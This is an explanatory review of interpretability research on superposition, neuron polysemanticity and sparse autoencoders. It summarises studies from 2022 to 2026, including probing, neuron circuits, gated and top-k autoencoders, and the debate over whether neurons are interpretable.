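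*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes roughly this position. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also cites, as evidence, a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

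Neurons can also be hard to interpret without superposition. The web post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three such cases. In the simplest, a layer has enough dimensions for all its features, but their directions don't line up with the neurons. For example, two features could lie along the diagonals of a two-neuron layer. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the features are at right angles and don't interfere. The other two cases are nonlinear features and representations that don't break down into features at all.

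So an experiment that finds messy neurons doesn't establish superposition, and one that finds tidy neurons doesn't refute it.

### Sparse probes in language models

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use at most k neurons, and varied k. A feature that can be predicted from one neuron may have its own neuron, while a feature that can only be predicted from several may be in superposition. The researchers probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

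The best evidence of superposition came from compound words. "Social security" is two tokens, but means something that neither word means alone. Such phrases are good candidates for superposition because a model has to recognise a huge number of them, and they seldom interfere with one another, since only one phrase of a given length can end at any one token. For each of 21 compounds, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fired on the whole phrase but not on other phrases sharing one of its words. They found many that seemed to detect their compound almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

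A few such neurons together can still identify a phrase. Suppose three neurons each fire at strength 1 for "social security" and for 50 other phrases, and no two share any other phrase. Their sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons in one layer whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. They believed this was the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model. The weights were also consistent with superposition. An idealised model of the mechanism predicts large input weights and strongly negative biases, and both were most pronounced in the first quarter of the layers.

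These results are good evidence that early layers spread phrases over several polysemantic neurons. They are weaker evidence that a layer has more features than neurons, because 21 compounds are far fewer than the thousands of neurons in most of these layers. The claim that features outnumber neurons is an inference from how many phrases a model must presumably handle.

Composition can also look like superposition in probing results. A model might represent a living female footballer with three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing football. A probe limited to one neuron would do badly and a probe with three would do well, even though each neuron has a single meaning. Gurnee and colleagues point out this problem, which affects their evidence from compound words less because they also examined what else those neurons responded to.

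The same study found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to respond to only one thing, such as French text or code in the Go programming language. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest, and barely affected other text. Gurnee and colleagues warn that they couldn't rule out that these neurons also respond to other, rarer things, since that would mean searching billions of tokens. Even so, the study gave evidence that some neurons are worth studying individually, along with the first clear evidence of superposition in language models.

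The preprint appeared in May 2023, eight months after the toy models paper, and was later published in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). Most of the team was at MIT, Harvard and Northeastern, but one member, Neel Nanda, had worked on Anthropic's earlier papers, so the study was not wholly independent of the group behind those papers.

### Asking people to compare neurons and dictionaries

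In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find dictionary elements easier to interpret than neurons. They ran three online experiments with 481 participants, using two vision networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. They counted a neuron or dictionary element as interpretable if people could recognise a common visual pattern in the images that activated it most and then identify that pattern in new images. The dictionaries came from methods such as sparse autoencoders and non-negative matrix factorisation, an older technique that builds each activation vector out of non-negative parts.

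People consistently found the dictionary elements easier to interpret than the neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 only when the researchers compared dictionary elements instead of neurons, apparently because ResNet50's features were less aligned with its neurons. Colin and colleagues published the final version in TMLR in 2026.

This is the most direct evidence here that neurons can be a poor choice of unit to interpret, since the researchers asked people to judge interpretability rather than inferring it from a formula. However, the images that activate a neuron most may not represent everything it does, and they don't show how the network uses it. Dictionary features can also be easier to interpret than neurons without superposition, if the network's features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with its neurons. The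 experiments therefore support using dictionaries for these vision networks, but they don't establish that superposition is why the neurons are hard to interpret.

### A small circuit of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the main refereed challenge to the case against using neurons as units of analysis. The team worked at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and at Stanford, and included Jacob Steinhardt, who had also tested the claims about induction heads. Researchers who trace circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour, had mostly used either large components, such as whole attention heads, or sparse autoencoder features. They tended to assume that a circuit made of neurons would be too large to be useful.

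Arora and colleagues compared the options on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". After "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. For each type of unit, they proceeded as follows:

1. They estimated how much each unit contributes to the model's preference for the correct verb, using 300 pairs of sentences per task.
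2. They kept the k units with the largest contributions and set all the others to their average activation over the dataset.
3. They measured how much of the preference remained on 40 further pairs.

If m is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing)

where "with nothing" means that every unit is at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the model. To check that they hadn't missed anything important, they also removed the circuit and kept the rest. The same fraction should then be close to 0.

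Two changes made neurons competitive. The first was to use the activations of the neurons themselves. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which the model computes by multiplying those activations by a matrix to return to the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. Each of those 4,096 numbers mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer, so there is little reason for it to mean anything by itself. Switching to neuron activations made circuits about 100 times smaller, so some of the earlier evidence against neurons was about MLP outputs instead.

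The other change was a better way to estimate contributions. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a unit's effect over several steps between its activations on the two sentences in a pair. It is noisy in deep models and required ten backward passes here. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which needs only one backward pass because it holds the non-linear parts of the model fixed. They used this simplified model only to select neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

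With both changes, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect scores on both tests, and neurons matched sparse autoencoder features in sparsity. The abstract's figure of about 10² therefore gives only the order of magnitude. The researchers also treated the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units. Results on two of Google's Gemma 2 models supported the conclusion, as did a version of the experiment that selected neurons without paired sentences.

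A circuit of 200 neurons may still be hard to understand. When the team also traced the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. Setting the other neurons to their average values preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons need to account only for the choice between singular and plural. A neuron in the circuit may also have unrelated functions that don't show up in sentences about parents and athletes. The experiment shows that a model can concentrate a behaviour in few neurons, which is compatible with superposition.

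A second experiment tested whether the neurons were interpretable. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used cross-layer transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, to trace how a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues repeated the study with neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's, including one for Texas and one for saying "Austin". When Arora and colleagues weakened the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

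The match with Anthropic's groups is striking because the model and method were different. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, knowing which groups they were looking for, and the other 234 may be harder to explain. The single neuron's effect across 50 questions is better evidence because it didn't depend on finding a group for every neuron. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

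### The web posts of late 2026

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a much broader claim. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can understand most neurons in modern networks directly, and that the original evidence for superposition was a mistake. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found that evidence in 2019 and presented it in *Zoom In*. They saw a car feature in the vision network InceptionV1 apparently spread across unrelated dog neurons, and thought that later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

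The essay also describes an experiment on InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. In versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars rather than particular kinds of car, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things. These results are a problem for the idea that a shortage of neurons made the original network hard to read. They might also explain some of the results of Colin and colleagues, who found that neurons did worst in deep layers. Repeating their test on the retrained network would show whether people who don't already know what to look for agree with Cammarata.

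Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata cautions that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing.

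That second choice matters a great deal because the essay attributes most remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. The history makes the connection understandable, but an inventive reader can connect almost any two things. The 90% figure would be more convincing if independent raters reached it without knowing the neurons' histories, and if they also rated random mixtures of neurons for comparison.

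*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion study, used more objective measures. Thomas McGrath, a co-author, had solved the smallest toy model of superposition exactly in 2022. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

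They first silenced the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using the description, another model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a removed neuron from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

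The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because even a rough description can distinguish a passage about Colorado from random text. Simulation is a harder test because it uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token, but the 73% applies only where activations are high. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more modest conclusion than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

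On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a related conclusion by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One of them did the work as part of Anthropic's Fellows programme. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output has a single function, promoting the name "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

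In a second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

### What the percentages measure

The figures of 90%, 92.2% and 1% are percentages of different things. Cammarata counts neuron poles, Tigges and colleagues count activations, and Shone and Dunlap count sampled cases in which a neuron contributes to the output.

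| Work | Networks | Question tested | Where published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Pythia | How many neurons does it take to detect a feature? | TMLR, 2023 |
| Colin and colleagues | ResNet50, VGG16 | Can people recognise what a unit responds to? | TMLR, 2026 |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 | How few neurons can reproduce a behaviour? | ICML 2026 |
| Cammarata | InceptionV1, Qwen3-32B and others | Do a neuron's activations have one main theme? | Goodfire's site, October 2026 |
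| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Which activations matter, and can a description predict them? | Goodfire's site, November 2026 |
| Shone and Dunlap | Open models, including Llama 3.1 8B | Does a neuron add unrelated concepts at once? | Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, November 2026 |

Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the networks tested. The Pythia models of 2023 use ordinary MLPs, while Llama and Qwen use gated ones, in which each neuron multiplies two signals. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating lets a model represent more features while staying sparse, and that mixtures of experts also favour sparsity. Early-layer neurons in Pythia could then mix features as much as Gurnee and colleagues found, while most neurons in Qwen mix them as little as Cammarata estimates. Running the same test on both kinds of model would check this better than comparing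 these papers.

Arora and colleagues presented the narrower challenge, which concerns the size of circuits on specific tasks, in a peer-reviewed paper at ICML 2026. The broader claim, that most neurons have one main function, has appeared only on company websites, much as superposition itself did in 2022. The posts are too recent for the lack of peer review to count against them, since conferences take months to review papers. For now, readers have to rely on the researchers' own checks and on informal replies.

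### Replies and the remaining case for superposition

The replies so far mostly question how general Goodfire's results are. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire study. They tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models.

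They also found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. When they included it and ranked all the active neurons together, the same model needed 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens.

These results weaken the claim that modern models are sparse enough to read in full. They don't show that the neurons are polysemantic, since 286,000 neurons could each have a clear meaning and still be too many to follow. They are also compatible with the results of Arora and colleagues, whose 200 neurons only had to reproduce one grammatical choice, while inneratom-ai's had to preserve the model's predictions on ordinary text.

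In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used. A neuron that looks simple on common text may do something else on nonsense, malicious prompts or patterns the model has to learn from its context. A description of the neuron most needs to be accurate on these inputs, since one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues had raised a similar concern about rare features, and larger samples of ordinary text would only partly address it.

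*We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, an earlier web contribution, defends superposition directly, which none of the replies does, though it acknowledges that some features involve only a few neurons. It argues that if features are sparse, a well-trained network would be inefficient unless it represented more features than it has dimensions. On this view, it is more surprising that individual neurons mean anything at all than that superposition occurs. The argument is plausible for the residual stream, where space is scarce, and the neuron studies of 2026 do little to weaken it. However, it predicts superposition from efficiency and does not count the features in a real layer.

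Features may be harder to count in trained networks than in the toy model, where each feature has its own direction by assumption. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector (a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that made a language model perform a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one. If models often distinguish features by strength as well as direction, the number of directions will underestimate the number of features. Hewitt trained these vectors to have unusual effects, though, so it is unclear how often models use strength this way on ordinary text.

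## Sparse autoencoders in a web post and in conference papers

If a layer stores features in overlapping directions, researchers can't find them by looking at one neuron at a time. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed three approaches to this problem: training models that have no superposition, applying sparse dictionary learning to ordinary models, or combining the two. Just over a year later, two groups had shown that a simple kind of dictionary learning, the sparse autoencoder, finds interpretable features in small language models. The first group worked outside the large AI companies and published its paper at ICLR. Anthropic's team published its post on the Transformer Circuits Thread a few weeks after the first group's preprint.

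### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes one activation vector x from a language model, turns it into a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and rebuilds x from that list. The version that later papers usually start from has three parts:

1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_d from x, multiplies the result by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative numbers to zero: f = ReLU(W_e · (x − b_d) + b_e).
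2. The hidden layer holds the resulting strengths f_i, one for each learned feature. It usually has several times as many entries as x.
3. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction d_i and adds everything up: x' = b_d + Σ_i f_i · d_i.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

|x − x'|² + λ · Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the total strength of the active features multiplied by λ.

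This penalty favours sparse answers. For example, if a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the first two rebuild x = (1.2, 1.6) exactly with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, for a total of 2.8. The third rebuilds it exactly on its own with strength 2, so using the single feature gives a lower penalty. The directions must all have length one, since otherwise training could cut the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, without making anything sparser. Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but a count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training.

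In Anthropic's post *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that they tried several dictionary learning algorithms more powerful than the autoencoder. They chose the autoencoder because it can handle billions of activations and because its encoder resembles an MLP layer. A stronger algorithm might recover features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the model itself can't read.

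They had also tried to train models without superposition, and found that neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time. To see why, suppose a model has one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition.

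### From a forum report to two papers

In December 2022, three months after the superposition post, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* on a forum for AI safety research. They generated artificial activations from twice as many known directions as dimensions and trained autoencoders on them. They scored the results by finding the learned direction most similar to each true one and averaging the similarities. The autoencoders recovered the true directions across almost a tenfold range of sparsity penalties, and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. This surprised the researchers, who had thought an autoencoder might rebuild the data well from the wrong directions.

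The measurements on a six-layer language model looked so different from those in the artificial case that Sharkey and his coauthors drew no firm conclusion. They published anyway so that others could start building on the method. Sharkey later estimated that this had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. He also regretted including a very tentative estimate that a model with 256 dimensions held over 100,000 features, because many readers had taken it too seriously despite the warnings around it.

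In forum posts from June and July 2023, other researchers replicated parts of the report, applied the method to the residual stream of a small open model, and used a language model to check whether the features were interpretable. Sharkey supervised the resulting paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which came out as a preprint in September. Anthropic's post followed on 4 October.

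Bricken and colleagues call the other paper a parallel investigation by "our colleagues". They credit Sharkey's team with singling out the autoencoder when Anthropic was exploring it as one of several approaches. But the two projects weren't wholly separate. In its report, Conjecture thanks Trenton Bricken for comments, and it was Bricken who first built sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and argued for using them. Three days after Anthropic's post, one of Cunningham's co-authors published *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, which describes both teams as following Sharkey's lead but leaves open how directly the report influenced Anthropic. Anthropic thanked four of the preprint's five authors for comments, and they in turn thanked Adam Jermyn, one of Anthropic's authors.

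### What the two papers found

The methods were nearly the same, but the experiments complemented each other.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | One-layer transformer, trained twice from different random weights |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream, with 512 or 1,024 dimensions | 512 MLP neurons |
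| Dictionary size | 0.5 to 8 times the number of dimensions | 1 to 256 times the number of neurons |
| Activations used for training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Encoder and decoder | Share the same directions | Learn separate directions |
| Features that stop firing | Left as they are | Reset during training |
| Judges of interpretability | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | One of the authors, blinded, and Claude |

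Cunningham and colleagues scored each feature automatically. GPT-4 read passages that activated the feature and wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, dictionary features scored well above single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions and the directions found by older methods such as PCA. The advantage shrank with depth and had nearly vanished by the last layer. The descriptions were also far from perfect explanations of the features, with the first five features in one dictionary scoring between −0.11 and 0.57.

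The same paper tested whether the features affect behaviour. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on this prompt and on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", copied some of the feature strengths from the second run into the first, and measured how close the first run's predictions came to the second's. They needed fewer dictionary features than PCA components to get equally close. This is better evidence than the descriptions, because training an autoencoder uses no information about what the model does with its activations.

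The reconstructions were still missing a good deal. Replacing the activations in the third layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's output raised perplexity from 25 to 40, an extra loss of ln(40/25), or 0.47 nats per token. On MLP layers, many features never fired, so a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons could end up with fewer usable features than neurons, when the purpose was to find more.

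Anthropic's team got the method to work on an MLP layer, with separate encoder and decoder directions, regular resets of dead features and at least 160 times as much training data. Adam Jermyn scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. He sampled the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in the examples that activate them most. Out of a maximum of 14, the median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features. The sample was small (162 features and neurons in total) and the scorer was an author, but the gap is very large.

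One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. No neuron did anything similar; the closest responded to a mixture of languages. The researchers found a feature in the second transformer whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature. Across all features, the median correlation with the best match in the other transformer was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on a transformer with shuffled weights, they could make little sense of its features, apart from those for single tokens, so the interpretable features in the original transformers don't simply reflect patterns in the text.

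How many features the model uses remained unsettled. A dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A dictionary with 4,096 had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suggest that there may be an ideal set of fine-grained features, which smaller dictionaries summarise, but also that asking for the correct number may make no sense. Even if a large dictionary's features are all readable, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the model uses that many.

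Neel Nanda replicated the main result on another one-layer model and described the replication in a comment attached to the post. A significant fraction of the features were interpretable, but more than half hardly ever fired and had nearly identical encoder directions. He couldn't work out what that shared direction meant.

Cunningham and colleagues quickly took their work to refereed venues, presenting a poster at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop and then publishing the paper at ICLR 2024. The proceedings list it under Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). *Towards Monosemanticity* stayed on Anthropic's website.

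### Shrinkage and gated autoencoders

Both papers used the L1 penalty, which has a side effect. Suppose that an activation contains one feature at strength 1, that the autoencoder already has the right direction for it, and that λ is 0.2. Training then moves f towards the minimum of

(1 − f)² + 0.2 · f

The slope of the loss, −2 · (1 − f) + 0.2, is zero at f = 0.9. The loss there is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, compared with 0.20 at the correct answer, f = 1. The autoencoder therefore understates the feature by a tenth, although it could represent it perfectly. More generally, a feature of strength a comes out as a − λ/2, or as zero if a is smaller than λ/2. A feature of strength 0.2 would lose half its value, so weak features shrink the most in proportion.

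Statisticians have known about this effect, called shrinkage, since the 1990s. Sharkey pointed it out in a later comment on the Conjecture report. A reader replied with a similar calculation, in which a true value of 2 comes out as 3/2, and admitted they had thought L1 penalties were exactly the right tool.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a Google DeepMind paper that appeared at NeurIPS 2024, separated two jobs that the encoder had been doing at once. A gate decides which features are on, and a second calculation estimates how strong they are:

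f = [W_gate · (x − b_d) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag · (x − b_d) + b_mag)

The bracket is 1 for each feature whose gate score is positive and 0 for the others. The two matrices share the same directions and differ only in scale, so the change adds few parameters. Since an on/off step has no slope to learn from, Rajamanoharan and colleagues applied the penalty to the positive gate scores and added a term that rewards gate scores from which the decoder could rebuild x. In the example above, the gate score settles at 0.9, which is positive, so the feature is on. The second calculation is not penalized, so it can settle at 1.

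Tests of gated autoencoders covered a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, with several places tested in each of the two larger models. Gated autoencoters typically needed half as many active features as the older design for the same quality of reconstruction. To make the comparison fair, the older design had 50% more features, which offset the extra compute needed to train the gated version.

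Shrinkage was the smaller part of the problem. The DeepMind team took an ordinary autoencoder, froze its directions and relearned only the strengths. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the gap to the gated version. The penalty had evidently also led training to worse directions, which rescaling the output cannot fix.

Better reconstruction didn't clearly make the features easier to understand. Raters who didn't know which autoencoder a feature came from judged 342 features as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. With these ratings scored from 0 to 2, the gated features averaged 0.13 higher than the others, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and p = 0.06. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude only that the two kinds of feature are comparably interpretable.

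Four months after DeepMind's preprint, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), a study of models trained on board games, already described the gated design alongside the original.

### Larger models and top-k autoencoders

In May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied three sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model at the time. This answered the main doubt about the 2023 post, which was whether a method that worked on a one-layer transformer would work on a model that people use. *How Many Features are Active at Once?*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's figure of fewer than 300 active features per token on average for each autoencoder. The largest had 34 million features, so on average fewer than one in 100,000 was active on a given token.

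The advance was mostly in scale. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by one of Cunningham's co-authors, describes the architecture as almost identical to the one both teams had used eight months earlier. The same post questions naming features after their strongest examples. From Anthropic's graph, the commentator estimated by eye that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature was clearly about the bridge in less than 10% of its activations. Jermyn had sampled weak activations in 2023 to avoid this mistake. A more basic worry was that nobody had shown that dictionary learning could find a feature chosen in advance, which matters when checking a model for something dangerous.

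OpenAI followed a month later. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, later an ICLR 2025 paper, removed the L1 penalty altogether. Their encoder keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, an idea that Makhzani and Frey had published in 2013:

f = TopK(W_e · (x − b_d))

With k = 2, scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 become 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0. The training loss is only the reconstruction error, so no penalty pulls the remaining strengths towards zero. Researchers can set the number of active features directly by choosing k, instead of searching for a suitable λ.

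To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the same features active and searched for the strengths that best rebuilt the activation. These were higher on average than the actual strengths in ordinary autoencoders, but not in top-k autoencoders. As in DeepMind's experiment, correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap between the old method and the new one. Two teams with different designs had now found that the penalty did harm beyond shrinkage.

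OpenAI's largest autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Dead features had been a serious obstacle at this size. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest autoencoder were alive, and up to 90% died in OpenAI's own experiments without countermeasures. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% with two changes. They started each feature's encoder and decoder in the same direction, and added a training term that makes dead features model whatever the live ones have missed. OpenAI's autoencoder therefore had about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic's, which was twice its size.

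Gao and colleagues also showed that a common measure of success overstates how well autoencoders work. Bricken and colleagues had measured how much of the damage from deleting the MLP layer their features could undo, and reported 79% for the main dictionary and 94.5% for the largest. OpenAI's autoencoder scored 98.2% on the equivalent test, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The score is so high because deleting the residual stream ruins a model's predictions, which makes any reasonable reconstruction look good by comparison. Deleting the MLP of a one-layer model does less damage, so Anthropic's percentages are probably less inflated than OpenAI's.

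Bigger dictionaries may not solve this. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error on GPT-4 as a function of the total number of features and the number active at once. With 32 active features, the formula gives an error of about 30% of the variance for a dictionary of 16 million features, and the error levels off at about 20% however large the dictionary becomes. They suggest that some of the remaining error may be unstructured noise, or structure that autoencoders can't capture.

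A dictionary with an unlimited number of directions could rebuild every activation from a single feature and explain nothing, so OpenAI's team added tests besides reconstruction error. They looked for a single feature that tracks each of 61 yes/no properties of text, such as whether its tone is positive or negative. They also removed features one at a time to see how many output tokens each affected. Larger dictionaries generally did better on both tests, but the team acknowledges that many GPT-4 features still responded to more than one thing, and that requiring exactly k active features on every token is probably not ideal.

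Top-k autoencoders remain in use. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, chose them specifically to avoid shrinkage.

### Sparse feature circuits

The papers described so far mostly examine features one at a time. Marks, Rager and colleagues connected features into circuits in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They argued that circuits made of attention heads or neurons are hard to use because each unit does several unrelated things, so they built circuits from autoencoder features instead. The preprint came out in March 2024, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2025.

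Marks and colleagues used the circuits in a method called SHIFT, which reduces a model's reliance on misleading correlations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains the method with the example of a classifier that has to tell doctors from nurses using short biographies, but has learned to rely on gender. A person looks through the features in the classifier's circuit and removes those that respond to irrelevant cues, such as feminine pronouns. SHIFT depends on features that a person can understand, so it tests their interpretability, which reconstruction error doesn't measure. They also automated the search for circuits by grouping a model's predictions into behaviours, and found thousands of circuits without choosing the behaviours by hand.

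What the autoencoders fail to reconstruct still passes through the model, so the circuits have to include it as error terms that nobody can interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the results a success for sparse autoencoders, but note that many error terms remain. They also warn that their own gate makes it harder to estimate each feature's influence reliably. Marks and colleagues estimated this by tracking how the output changes as activations change in small steps, which is less reliable when a gate switches abruptly. The case against neurons weakened in 2026, when Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

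### Why there was almost no lag

The first independent preprint appeared shortly before *Towards Monosemanticity* and twelve months after the 2022 post that proposed dictionary learning as a response to superposition.

| Work | First date | Months after the superposition post | Written at | Main conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture's interim report | December 2022 | 3 | A company | None |
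| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2023 | 12 | Non-profit and independent groups | ICLR 2024 |
| Bricken and colleagues | October 2023 | 13 | Anthropic | None |
| Marks and colleagues | March 2024 | 18 | Mostly universities | ICLR 2025 |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | April 2024 | 19 | Google DeepMind | NeurIPS 2024 |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | May 2024 | 20 | Anthropic | None |
| Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | 21 | OpenAI | ICLR 2025 |

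The twelve-month figure is a better measure of uptake. Cunningham and colleagues were working on the problem described in the superposition post, using a method that Conjecture had already made public. They weren't responding to Anthropic's October post, which came later.

The work also took little computing power. Cunningham and colleagues could train an autoencoder on an open model in less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so a small group without a large company's computers could keep pace. And the field was small enough for news of a promising method to spread without a conference. In April 2024, Anthropic's team estimated on the Transformer Circuits Thread that perhaps 50 people in the world worked full time on mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them at Anthropic. Many of these 50 were already commenting on one another's drafts.

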